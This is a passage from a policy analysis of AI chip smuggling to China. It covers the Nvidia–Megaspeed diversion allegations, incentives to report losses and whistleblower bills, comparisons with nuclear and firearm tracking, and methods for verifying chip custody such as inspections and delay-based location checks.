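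The size of the servers is not enough to prevent smuggling. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million that had allegedly gone to China. One of the accused had asked for a driver with a forklift. Losing access to Nvidia's repairs also matters less now that independent companies in Shenzhen repair its chips.

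Nvidia also says it has checked its customers' hardware. In an October 2026 interview, Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026)). The company called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers.

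Nvidia has not published a physical count, which would be better evidence than any of the estimates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's reporting that Nvidia checked more warehouses in December 2025 and said, without giving a number, that they held the missing hardware. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

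Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told officials how many chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed, its count was 50,000 too low. It is unclear whether these are the same 50,000 chips that Epoch AI counts as possibly missing. But if Nvidia did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought, finding every chip on Nvidia's list would not prove that none were missing.

When Chinese military procurement documents came to light, Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo told the New York Times that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, which made the quantities in the documents tiny (Tom's Hardware). That is a fair reply to a count like C4ADS's, but not to the Company-1 allegations, which involve some 80,000 chips in a single scheme. Those allegations are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's later claim that known diversion is insignificant beside the computing capacity China already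 has. Even after the rough discounts above, the known cases come to about an eighth of what China bought legally or made itself.

### Is the gap large enough to justify new duties?

The smallest of Epoch AI's totals, roughly 90,000 chips from the discounted cases, is the strongest evidence for new duties because it does not depend on a guess about undetected smuggling. Those chips would have cost nearly $3 billion at the prices in the Company-1 case. BIS has little money to deal with a problem of that size. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million.

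This seems enough to justify cheap measures, such as adding serial numbers to the monthly reports that exporters already file. CNAS would go a little further and have companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Regular audits of every foreign data centre would cost far more, and the case for them depends on whether the true total is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI accepts that the available evidence is not enough to tell which.

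Starting with the cheap measures would improve the estimate. If BIS had the serial numbers and sent inspectors to look for a few hundred exported chips picked at random each year, the share they could not find would give it a loss rate based on observation.

### Losses outside the estimates

These figures include stolen chips only if they went to China. They exclude chips that a recycler resold instead of destroying, and servers that are still in the right building under the wrong serial number. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burned out, so some of the chips in its total for China may no longer work.

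The totals also exclude chips diverted to countries other than China. They would not include the servers that Foshan Runli offered to Russian customers, if those servers exist. WireScreen counted dozens of the company's advertisements for restricted chips after November 2025, according to TechRadar, and Foshan Runli was one of several Chinese companies making such offers.

These other losses could be large. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents when ChinaTalk made its estimate. If owners had lost track of 1 per cent of them through ordinary theft, careless disposal or bad records, that would be 200,000, nearly a third of Epoch AI's figure for smuggling. The true rate might be 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent.

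The smuggling estimates support checking whether a chip has gone to China, as the Chip Security Act would require. They provide much less support for a registry that follows every chip in every country, because much of the extra benefit would come from finding thefts and mistakes, which nobody has estimated. Anyone estimating those losses would have to start with the companies that hold the chips.

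## Whether holders report what they lose

Companies that lose AI chips seldom have a legal duty to tell a government, so nobody has measured how well they would comply with one. Indirect evidence comes from what each company would gain or lose by reporting, and from how holders of other tracked goods behave where they must already report losses.

### What a report would cost each company

The cloud firm in Jakarta that is missing six of its 50 servers has a good reason to report the loss if burglars took them, because insurers usually want prompt notice and often a police report before they pay. But many property policies exclude dishonesty by the insured company's own staff and shortages discovered only in a stock count. If the firm finds the servers missing during a count, it may have no insurance claim and still have to explain the loss. Its supplier will treat the loss as a red flag,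 and its lender may treat it as a default.

The colocation provider may know more about a loss than its tenant does, since it controls the loading bay and keeps the gate logs. But telling anyone would mean admitting that equipment left the building without permission, which would worry other tenants.

An insurer that pays a claim for a stolen server usually gains the right to the server if it is found, so the insurer has a reason to look for it. Car insurers in the United States share theft records through an industry body to help find stolen cars. But an insurer normally has no duty to report a theft to BIS, and it will not search for a server if it never paid a claim for it. A lessor has even less reason to search once the customer has paid the agreed sum for a lost machine.

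A reseller that reports a customer for illegally reselling chips would lose that customer and invite questions about its own checks. The chip designer has more to lose from a scandal, but under the knowledge standard it also benefits from not knowing. In a prepared statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after 11 hours of questions behind closed doors, Huang agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted, according to the Democrat Gregory Meeks. The Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority said Huang could not recall, or did not know, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped.

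Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 without a government order. But a company's own block doesn't bind other suppliers, and some apparently kept sending Nvidia hardware to the group.

The government can also withhold useful information from sellers. BIS can tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says BIS never issued one about Megaspeed. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns, and Senator Tim Scott has asked for a list of every such letter since January 2025. Sellers might report more readily if BIS warned them in return.

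### Self-disclosure to BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement* page presents voluntary self-disclosure as a way for exporters to reduce their penalties. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, anyone, including someone who has broken no rule, may notify BIS of a violation and ask permission for dealings that the violation would otherwise make illegal. BIS reviews requests to return unlawfully exported items to the United States with a presumption of approval. A server builder that found one of the Jakarta machines in Shenzhen could therefore ask to take it back without admitting a violation of its own.

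Few companies use these channels. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates 660 reports of possible violations a year, each taking just under three hours to prepare, according to PolicyRisk's *Report Export Rule Breakers*, a summary of a 2026 government notice. The estimate covers all controlled goods. By comparison, BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

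Making disclosure easier has not clearly led to more of it. In 2022 BIS promised to settle minor cases within 60 days, with a warning letter or no action. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, later said this had sped up the cases but had not changed the number of disclosures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In September 2024 BIS wrote several such changes into its regulations and tied penalties more closely to the value of the transaction.

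Companies cannot tell from the large cases how much disclosing a violation would help them, because the violations differed in so many ways. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the German manufacturer Bosch disclosed that it had supplied Huawei without the necessary licences. Bosch paid about $36 million in June 2026, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the disclosure and Bosch's cooperation. Four months earlier, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials had paid about $252 million, which was twice the value of its sales and the most the law allows. But Seagate, which had not disclosed its sales of hard drives to Huawei, paid $300 million in 2023 on goods worth about $1.1 billion, or 27 per cent of their value.

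Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm, warns that companies may prefer to resolve problems internally if the government starts punishing self-disclosures more severely.

### Why a heavier penalty can produce fewer reports

BIS's penalty guidelines set a more exact discount for companies that come forward, halving the upper limit on the starting penalty. Without the discount, that limit is the value of the transaction in an ordinary case and the statutory maximum in an egregious one.

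Suppose the Jakarta firm discovers that its own manager sold the six servers to a buyer in China. At $250,000 each, they were worth $1.5 million. In an ordinary case the firm faces up to $750,000 if it confesses and up to $1.5 million if BIS finds out by itself. On fines alone, confession is the cheaper choice only if

$750,000 < chance of discovery × $1,500,000

so the chance of discovery has to exceed 50 per cent. Epoch AI's guess is that investigators detect about 25 per cent of chip smuggling. At that rate silence has an expected cost of $375,000, half the cost of confessing. Doubling both penalties for an egregious case makes no difference to the comparison.

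Real companies also weigh how the government treats disclosure and concealment. Many that report a violation pay no penalty. In fiscal 2025, BIS issued 455 warning letters but completed only 53 cases with civil penalties. BIS treats a deliberate decision to conceal a serious violation as an aggravating factor. A company that is caught can also be prosecuted or placed on the Entity List, which an established cloud firm would fear more than a fine.

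The same arithmetic applies to Belfield's rule that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. The rule would encourage care, but a holder can choose between admitting the loss and hiding it, so the most it expects to pay is the smaller of these two amounts:

- the penalty for a loss it admits
- the penalty for a loss it hides, multiplied by the chance of discovery

If the penalty for hiding the loss of six servers is $1.5 million and the chance of discovery is 25 per cent, a holder that hides the loss faces an expected penalty of $375,000. If lawmakers raised the penalty for an admitted loss above that figure, a holder willing to lie would stop reporting losses and take no more care to prevent them. To get both more care and honest reports, lawmakers would have to keep the penalty for a prompt, honest report low and either punish concealment more harshly or make discovery more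 likely.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations, to make discovery more likely. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, with a substitute text (Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025)). Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists no action on the House version after it left committee on 22 April. The Senate bill was still pending in the House in June. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* names three chip bills that congressional leaders had cleared for the final defence package by 4 December, and this bill is not among them. It therefore appears not to have become law, although the House could still pass it.

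*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a whistleblower programme that copies one at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would run a secure website for reports. A person whose original information led to a fine would receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Fines would pay for the programme.

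The rewards could be large. In July 2025, BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems for supplying chip-design tools to blacklisted Chinese parties. If an employee's report had led to a penalty of that size and BIS had collected all of it, the employee would have received between $9.5 million and $28.5 million.

Whistleblowers already have other options. The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists a Justice Department pilot programme for export controls and a Treasury programme for sanctions. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) argues that the Treasury programme does not clearly cover violations of the export-control statute, so a person who reports one may have no right to a reward. The lawyers who run the site represent whistleblowers and would gain from a new scheme, but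 the gap they describe follows from the list of statutes the Treasury programme covers.

Foreign citizens could claim rewards too, according to the office of Representative Kean, the House sponsor. This matters because most people who see servers leave a warehouse in Jakarta or Johor are not Americans. A warehouse worker who watched the manager load the six servers might expect $150,000 to $450,000 from a $1.5 million fine. The bill would also protect people from retaliation, although an Indonesian worker would have trouble using an American law against an Indonesian employer.

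The worker might also get nothing. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which summarises the House version, says a reward is due only if the collected fine exceeds $1 million. The maximum fine for a single $250,000 server would normally be about $500,000, so an employee who spotted the first theft would have a financial reason to wait for more thefts before reporting it. The worker would also get no reward if the fine fell on a shell company that had already closed, because BIS could not collect it. A local theft that breaks no export rule would earn no reward either, even if the owner had concealed it for years.

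The bill's best effect may be on employers. If the Jakarta firm thought that a possible reward for its staff had raised the chance of discovery from 25 to 60 per cent, the expected cost of silence would rise to $900,000, above the $750,000 cost of confessing.

Critics worry that rewards would attract false or exaggerated tips, lead employees to bypass their company's own compliance staff, and leave BIS with more reports than it can handle. The last worry is the most serious because of the 60-day deadline. But BIS is growing, and Miller & Chevalier reports that it received an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work in fiscal 2026. It has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

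### Where the duty to report already exists

Governments already require people to account for some dangerous goods. The rules differ in who reports and in whether anyone has to count.

| Goods | Who reports | How soon | Regular count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large radioactive sources in the United States | Sender and receiver, separately | By the end of the next business day; immediately for a serious loss | Every January, against the national database |
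| Nuclear material in the United States | Shipper and receiver | Shipper by the next working day; receiver within 10 days of delivery | Generally at least once a year |
| Guns held by licensed US dealers | The dealer, or the sender if a gun disappears in transit | Within 48 hours of discovering a theft or loss | None required |
| The most sensitive US weapons sent to Ukraine | US embassy staff, partly from Ukrainian counts | First inventory within 90 days of arrival | Every year |

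**Radioactive sources.** Hospitals and factories use sealed radioactive sources to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tracked the most dangerous ones individually since 2009, in a database that covers tens of thousands of sources and roughly 1,400 licence holders. This database is the closest existing equivalent to a chip registry with two-sided reporting.

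Holders can lose track of smaller radioactive sources when the regulator rarely contacts them. Many factories have gauges with such a source inside. They could buy these without applying for an individual licence, but had to report any loss or transfer. When the commission sampled these holders between 1984 and 1986, about 15 per cent could not account for all their devices, and many did not know the rules. Hardly any of those with missing devices can have been smugglers. The commission later made holders of the riskier gauges register every year, which at least reminds them that they have one.

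A registry can also fail to record items in the first place. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that its investigators had used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two American suppliers. Each purchase was below the tracking threshold, but together they could have exceeded it. If a chip registry had a minimum size for recording, a smuggler could stay below it by splitting up purchases.

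Gun dealers must report missing guns to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and to local police. In 2012 they reported about 16,700 missing guns and described nearly two-thirds of them as lost rather than stolen. So dealers do report embarrassing losses, out of honesty or at least caution.

But a gun dealer's 48 hours to report a loss begin only when the dealer discovers it, and Congress has barred ATF from requiring dealers to take an annual inventory. A dealer that never counts its guns can go for years without having anything to report. In a 2013 review, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that nearly 175,000 guns had gone missing from dealers' inventories between 2004 and 2011. ATF inspections uncovered many of these losses, but more than half of dealers had not been inspected in the previous five years. A law requiring chip holders to report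 "any loss they discover" would have the same weakness.

**Weapons sent to Ukraine.** Some American weapons, such as shoulder-fired missiles and night-vision devices, need an inventory by serial number after delivery. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that these inventories were late for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of equipment, or 59 per cent. Few American staff were in Ukraine, the war restricted their travel, and the database had poor controls. The Ukrainians had begun to scan some of the weapons themselves and send in the results.

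The inspector general had not investigated whether anyone had diverted the weapons, and a late inventory is not evidence that anyone did. Both governments fell behind even though they wanted the system to work. BIS should therefore expect many late reports from chip holders, and would need a way to tell whether a late holder is busy or dishonest.

### The material balance

Operators of nuclear plants compare what they should have with what they can find. Inspectors call the result "material unaccounted for":

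material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

They also compare the amount the shipper recorded with the amount the receiver measured. The gap is called the shipper–receiver difference.

Repairs are likely to cause most of the confusion at a data centre. Suppose a data centre starts the quarter with 8,000 chips and receives 1,200, of which 1,120 are new and 80 are replacements for faulty ones. Its records show 640 going out, with 500 sold and 140 returned to the manufacturer for repair. On the last day, staff count 8,470 chips in the racks and the spares cupboard.

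8,000 + 1,200 − 640 − 8,470 = 90 chips unaccounted for

The operations manager then finds 60 faulty chips in a crate in the repair room, waiting for return labels, so the closing stock should have been 8,530. The manufacturer says it received 165 faulty chips, not 140, because a courier took 25 that nobody logged. That means shipments should have been 665.

8,000 + 1,200 − 665 − 8,530 = 5 chips unaccounted for

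If the data centre had been required to report at once, it would have told BIS that 90 chips were unaccounted for, 85 of which had an innocent explanation. With no deadline, it could keep looking for the last five indefinitely. A sensible compromise would give holders perhaps 30 days to reconcile the figures and then require them to report any chips still unaccounted for.

The count also has to use serial numbers. A technician could steal a working chip and put a dead one from the repair crate in its place on the shelf. If he then recorded the dead chip as returned to the manufacturer, the totals would still balance until someone compared them with the manufacturer's receipts. Checking the chip on the shelf against a list of serial numbers would reveal the swap.

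A plant's accounts of its nuclear material can reveal a leak. In April 2005, operators at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Sellafield, England, found that a broken pipe had spilled dissolved fuel containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed cell. They had inspected the plant by camera because the accounts showed less material reaching the next stage than the fuel going in should have supplied. The material never left the building, but the pipe had probably begun to leak months earlier, and staff had missed other signs.

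Records become less accurate when owners lend out their property. The US Energy Department owns nuclear material that it has provided to companies and universities. In 2009 its inspector general found that the department could not accurately account for the material at 15 of the 40 holders reviewed, and that it had written off some quantities without knowing what had happened to them. This happened even though the department kept a database and had a strong interest in keeping track of plutonium and uranium. A finance company with a list of leased servers is unlikely to do better unless it counts them on site.

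### How far the comparison holds

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. Some plutonium sticks to pipes, and every measurement has an error, so operators of a reprocessing plant never expect their measured stock to match their records exactly. Data centre operators can expect an exact match, because a chip is either there or not. Chips also come from fewer manufacturers. Belfield notes that the goods on the international control list for dual-use nuclear equipment have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. It should therefore be relatively easy to list every new chip.

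Keeping the list accurate afterwards is harder, because there are millions of AI chips and owners replace them within a few years. The American database of radioactive sources, by comparison, tracks tens of thousands of items.

Chips are also much more tempting to sell than radioactive sources. Almost nobody without a licence will buy a used cancer-therapy source, and a thief who opens one may die. A server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips can fetch about $1 million in China, and the buyer can use it immediately. Guns are a better comparison because they too have a large second-hand market and many small dealers. The system for guns is also the weakest of the four, though the ban on compulsory inventories explains some of that weakness.

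The largest difference is that most of these holders need a government's permission to have the goods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a hospital's licence, and ATF can revoke a dealer's for a wilful violation. Ukraine accepted monitoring as a condition of receiving weapons. A cloud firm in Warsaw that buys servers from a local reseller usually has no agreement with BIS.

BIS has the most influence over foreign companies when they want something from it. When it licenses a sale to the Jakarta firm, it could make an annual count by serial number a condition of the licence. If the firm did not submit the count, BIS could delay its next licence without proving that anyone knew six servers were missing.

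## Whether custody can be checked after handover

If BIS made the Jakarta firm submit an annual count, someone would still have to check that it was accurate. Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that BIS could have working within about a year, and rate each on its effectiveness and how much access it needs.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through documents | Low | Not invasive | Exporter, accredited auditor or BIS |
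| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | BIS or accredited auditor |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up | BIS or accredited auditor |
| Video walkthrough that an auditor directs | Medium | Relatively invasive | BIS or accredited auditor |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | BIS or an auditor picks the chips, and the holder sends them |
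| Delay-based location verification | High | Not invasive | Chipmaker builds the system, and the exporter or holder runs the check when BIS asks |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Accredited auditor, with BIS reviewing the risky cases |
| Audits of rented capacity | Medium | Relatively invasive | Cloud company compiles the figures for BIS or an auditor |

An accredited auditor would be a private inspector that BIS had approved. No such scheme exists yet.

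A "high" rating means state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional smugglers would all find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated evader could evade it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could do so alone. The two researchers rated the methods by judgement and did not test them. Their "high" for delay-based verification looks generous, because they also describe several ways to defeat it.

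Documents can show where a seller meant to send a chip. To find out where the chip is now, someone has to inspect it, ask for it back or get an electronic response from it.

### Visits and cameras

Before a visit, the data centre would send the inspector its export licence, its delivery logs, a map of its racks and a list of its chips' serial numbers. At the site, the inspector would check a random sample of chips against the list. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also confirm the identity of the people showing them round, look for tampered labels and check that the machines work. A smuggler can forge a serial number, so the best confirmation is to switch the chip on and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside it.

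A visit can be useful even if the list is poor. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and its only building has room for 1,000, an inspector can see that something is wrong without reading any labels.

US officials think Nvidia should have made the same comparison for the buyer in the Super Micro case, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a red flag. That answer is fair for a first order, since a new company may buy servers before its building is ready, but it is much less convincing after several large orders.

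Visits are slow and expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and use video elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors already monitor some material with cameras in tamper-evident containers. In a data centre, each fixed camera would have a digital certificate to prove which camera the pictures came from. It would also be in view of another camera, which would record anyone who interfered with it.

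Where fixed cameras are impractical, a staff member could carry a camera round the building and follow an auditor's instructions. The main danger is that AI could generate a fake video in real time. To make this harder, the auditor would ask the staff member to do things nobody could prepare for, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. This helps show that the video is live, but it is weaker evidence that the chip behind a label is the right one, so video rates below a visit.

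### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and ask the holders to send in those chips. Each holder would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check it and return it. If the chip arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate.

Sending a requested chip away would cause honest holders little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year, and BIS could lend it a replacement while the requested chip was away. Removing a chip from a newer system, such as the 72-chip rack that turned up in Shanghai, would probably disrupt more work.

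A smuggler could still meet the deadline for a single request. A flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so the smuggler could pull the chip out of a cluster in Shenzhen and have it back in Singapore the next day. Avellar and Grunewald would require holders to use an established courier, which would help if the courier collected the chip from its registered address. Frequent requests would help more, because a smuggler who flew 20 chips a month back through two sets of customs would be much more likely to get caught than one who flew back a single chip.

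The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a relabelled chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS would also need a registry of serial numbers and owners to know which chips to ask for and whom to ask.

### Timing a signal

Delay-based verification doesn't require a visitor or a courier. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the research organisation where Grunewald works, studied it in 2024 and preferred it to satellite positioning. *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains that GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and that researchers have built equipment to fake the signals for about $200.

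The delay-based check works like this:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature, to confirm that the answer came from that particular chip, and records how long the answer took.
4. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

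The signal has to go out and back, so the limit is

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose a cloud firm says its server is in Singapore, and the server answers a trusted machine in the same city in 10 milliseconds:

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light would need more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back, so the server cannot be in Hong Kong. It cannot be in mainland China either, because even the island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. But it could be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok, which are all within 1,500 km. The result supports the claim that the server has not gone to China but does little to show that it is in Singapore.

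A smuggler cannot defeat this check by leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The computer does not have the chip's key, so it would have to forward each number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which would take too long. Reusing old signatures would not work either, because the number is different every time.

### Honest chips that fail the test

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is weak evidence that it is far away. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, the cables do not run straight, and internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. IAPS found that a signal took about as long to travel between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

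The system's operator therefore has to choose which signal speed to assume. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo that answers a server in Osaka with a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China, so it passes the test. At the full speed of light, the limit is 1,400 km, which is just far enough to reach Shanghai, so the chip fails even though it is in Tokyo.

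The fibre limit is more convenient, but a determined smuggler might beat it with a radio or laser link. Nobody can beat the full speed of light, but IAPS thinks, based on its experiments with real delays, that tests using that limit might fail to clear a chip that is at its declared location more than half the time.

The best remedy is to put trusted servers close to the data centres. A server in Tokyo would probably have settled the question for the Tokyo chip at either speed. IAPS estimates that several dozen servers would be enough to cover the world, with most of them near China, Russia and other restricted countries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that measurements from several servers can be combined to narrow down a chip's position, but says such network methods are insufficient on their own.

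The estimated costs vary but are all small by the standards of the chip industry. IAPS estimates that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the software on the chips and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. They expect the work to take about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate of two to four years and describes the method's precision as relatively low.

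### Ways to cheat

A smuggler can easily delay a chip's answers by sending them on a detour. This does not help the smuggler if the chip must answer within a set time, because a slow chip fails the check. It could help against a more ambitious system that estimates each chip's location, because a longer delay widens the area where the chip might be. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, whose owner claims that it is in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 km away. A small extra delay would make both cities plausible.

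Making a chip's answers arrive faster is harder but possible. If the system assumes ordinary internet delays, a private fibre line can make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a large smuggler could afford. An attacker could also break into the trusted servers and falsify their measurements. In one study IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km.

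The most serious attack is to steal the chip's key. With a copy, a cheap computer in Singapore could sign every number correctly while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. Extracting a key takes specialised equipment, such as a focused ion beam, and a smuggler with 1,000 chips would presumably have to repeat the work for each one. These obstacles should deter a small dealer more than a government.

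Tee and Happel would instead use a physical fingerprint, the idea Sastry and colleagues called preliminary. Their program makes many parts of the chip race to update a shared counter and records the order of their updates, which differs from chip to chip. The server sends a starting number that changes the order, to prevent a smuggler from replaying an old recording.

They tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running it 10 times on each chip with each of two starting numbers. They used eight of every 10 runs as a reference and tried to match the other two to their chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

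That is a promising result from a small test, but the method is far from replacing keys. Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling millions apart, and nobody yet knows whether the patterns survive shipping, ageing or a change of temperature. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who could run the program 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 4,000 km of distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is safe only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip.

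### Chips that cannot answer

This method misses chips on isolated networks. It also misses chips on a lorry or in a warehouse, because a chip can respond only after someone has installed it and switched it on.

The system could still give a warning if the supplier expected a response from each chip by a certain date. If a customer took delivery of 400 chips in January and none had responded by June, the supplier would have good reason to ask for photographs or a visit. The customer might have an innocent explanation, such as waiting for a power connection, which the supplier could check with the electricity company.

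### Nvidia's software

Developers have built working versions of the delay-based check. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia had also demonstrated a version privately by December 2025, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia's version used the delay in communicating with the company's own servers, and an Nvidia official said it would locate a chip about as accurately as other internet-based services.

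Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, a free service. The customer installs a small program on its servers that reports each chip's condition to an online dashboard. Once a day, or on demand, the service uses the chip's built-in credentials to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its settings. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it collects.

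The software's identity check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The dashboard groups machines by site, but Nvidia's description of the released product does not mention measuring delays. A list of genuine chips grouped under "Singapore" is a useful inventory, though it is much weaker evidence of location than a signed answer received within 10 milliseconds.

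It also matters who sees the dashboard. If the Jakarta firm had used the software on its 50 servers, six of them would have stopped reporting as soon as somebody unplugged them. But the alert would have gone to the firm's own staff, possibly to the dishonest manager. The software does not share locations with Nvidia or the US government by default, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson said that regulators who wanted the data would contact the users directly.

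In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would also have to enrol. On 30 November, Nvidia announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States and promised to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

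These changes are substantial, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not explained how it will enforce them or what happens to a customer that refuses. The software covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the end of November, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000, by Bloomberg's count. Nvidia promised in December 2025 to revisit Megaspeed's data centres, but Infobae reports that in November 2026 it would not say whether it had.

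The requirement also applies only to companies that deal with Nvidia. On 3 December, Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and blamed "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. If he is right, the people who most need watching have no partnership with Nvidia to lose. The software might still help, because an official partner whose chips stopped reporting would have to explain which customer had them.

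### Auditing customer checks and rented capacity

The last two methods in the table deal with people rather than hardware. In an audit of customer checks, an accredited auditor would review whether an exporter had looked into who its buyers were. The exporter would then send the report to BIS, whose computers would compare it with licences and shipment records. If an exporter had shipped 5,000 chips to a company and filed no report on that company, the system would flag the gap. This would catch careless exporters, but it would not show where the chips had gone.

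An audit of rented capacity would check how much computing each cloud customer had used. The cloud company would calculate it from its logs and bills:

computing used = peak speed per chip × share of that speed in use × time × number of chips

Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November 2026 rule, which gave BIS a limit it could enforce through such audits. But the rule limits the capacity available to restricted companies, not the total they use. A Chinese customer that rented 1,520 H100s for 15 days would do the same amount of computing as one that rented 760 for 30 days, but it would have twice the rule's threshold available. The auditor would therefore need to know how many chips each customer had at any one time.

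Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud, so that they can catch customers that divide their work among several companies.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a list are missing, a random check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* checks find at least one missing chip is

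1 − (1 − f)^n

If 3 per cent of the chips on a list are missing and inspectors check 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 per cent. The chance is about the same whether the list contains 10,000 chips or 10 million.

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
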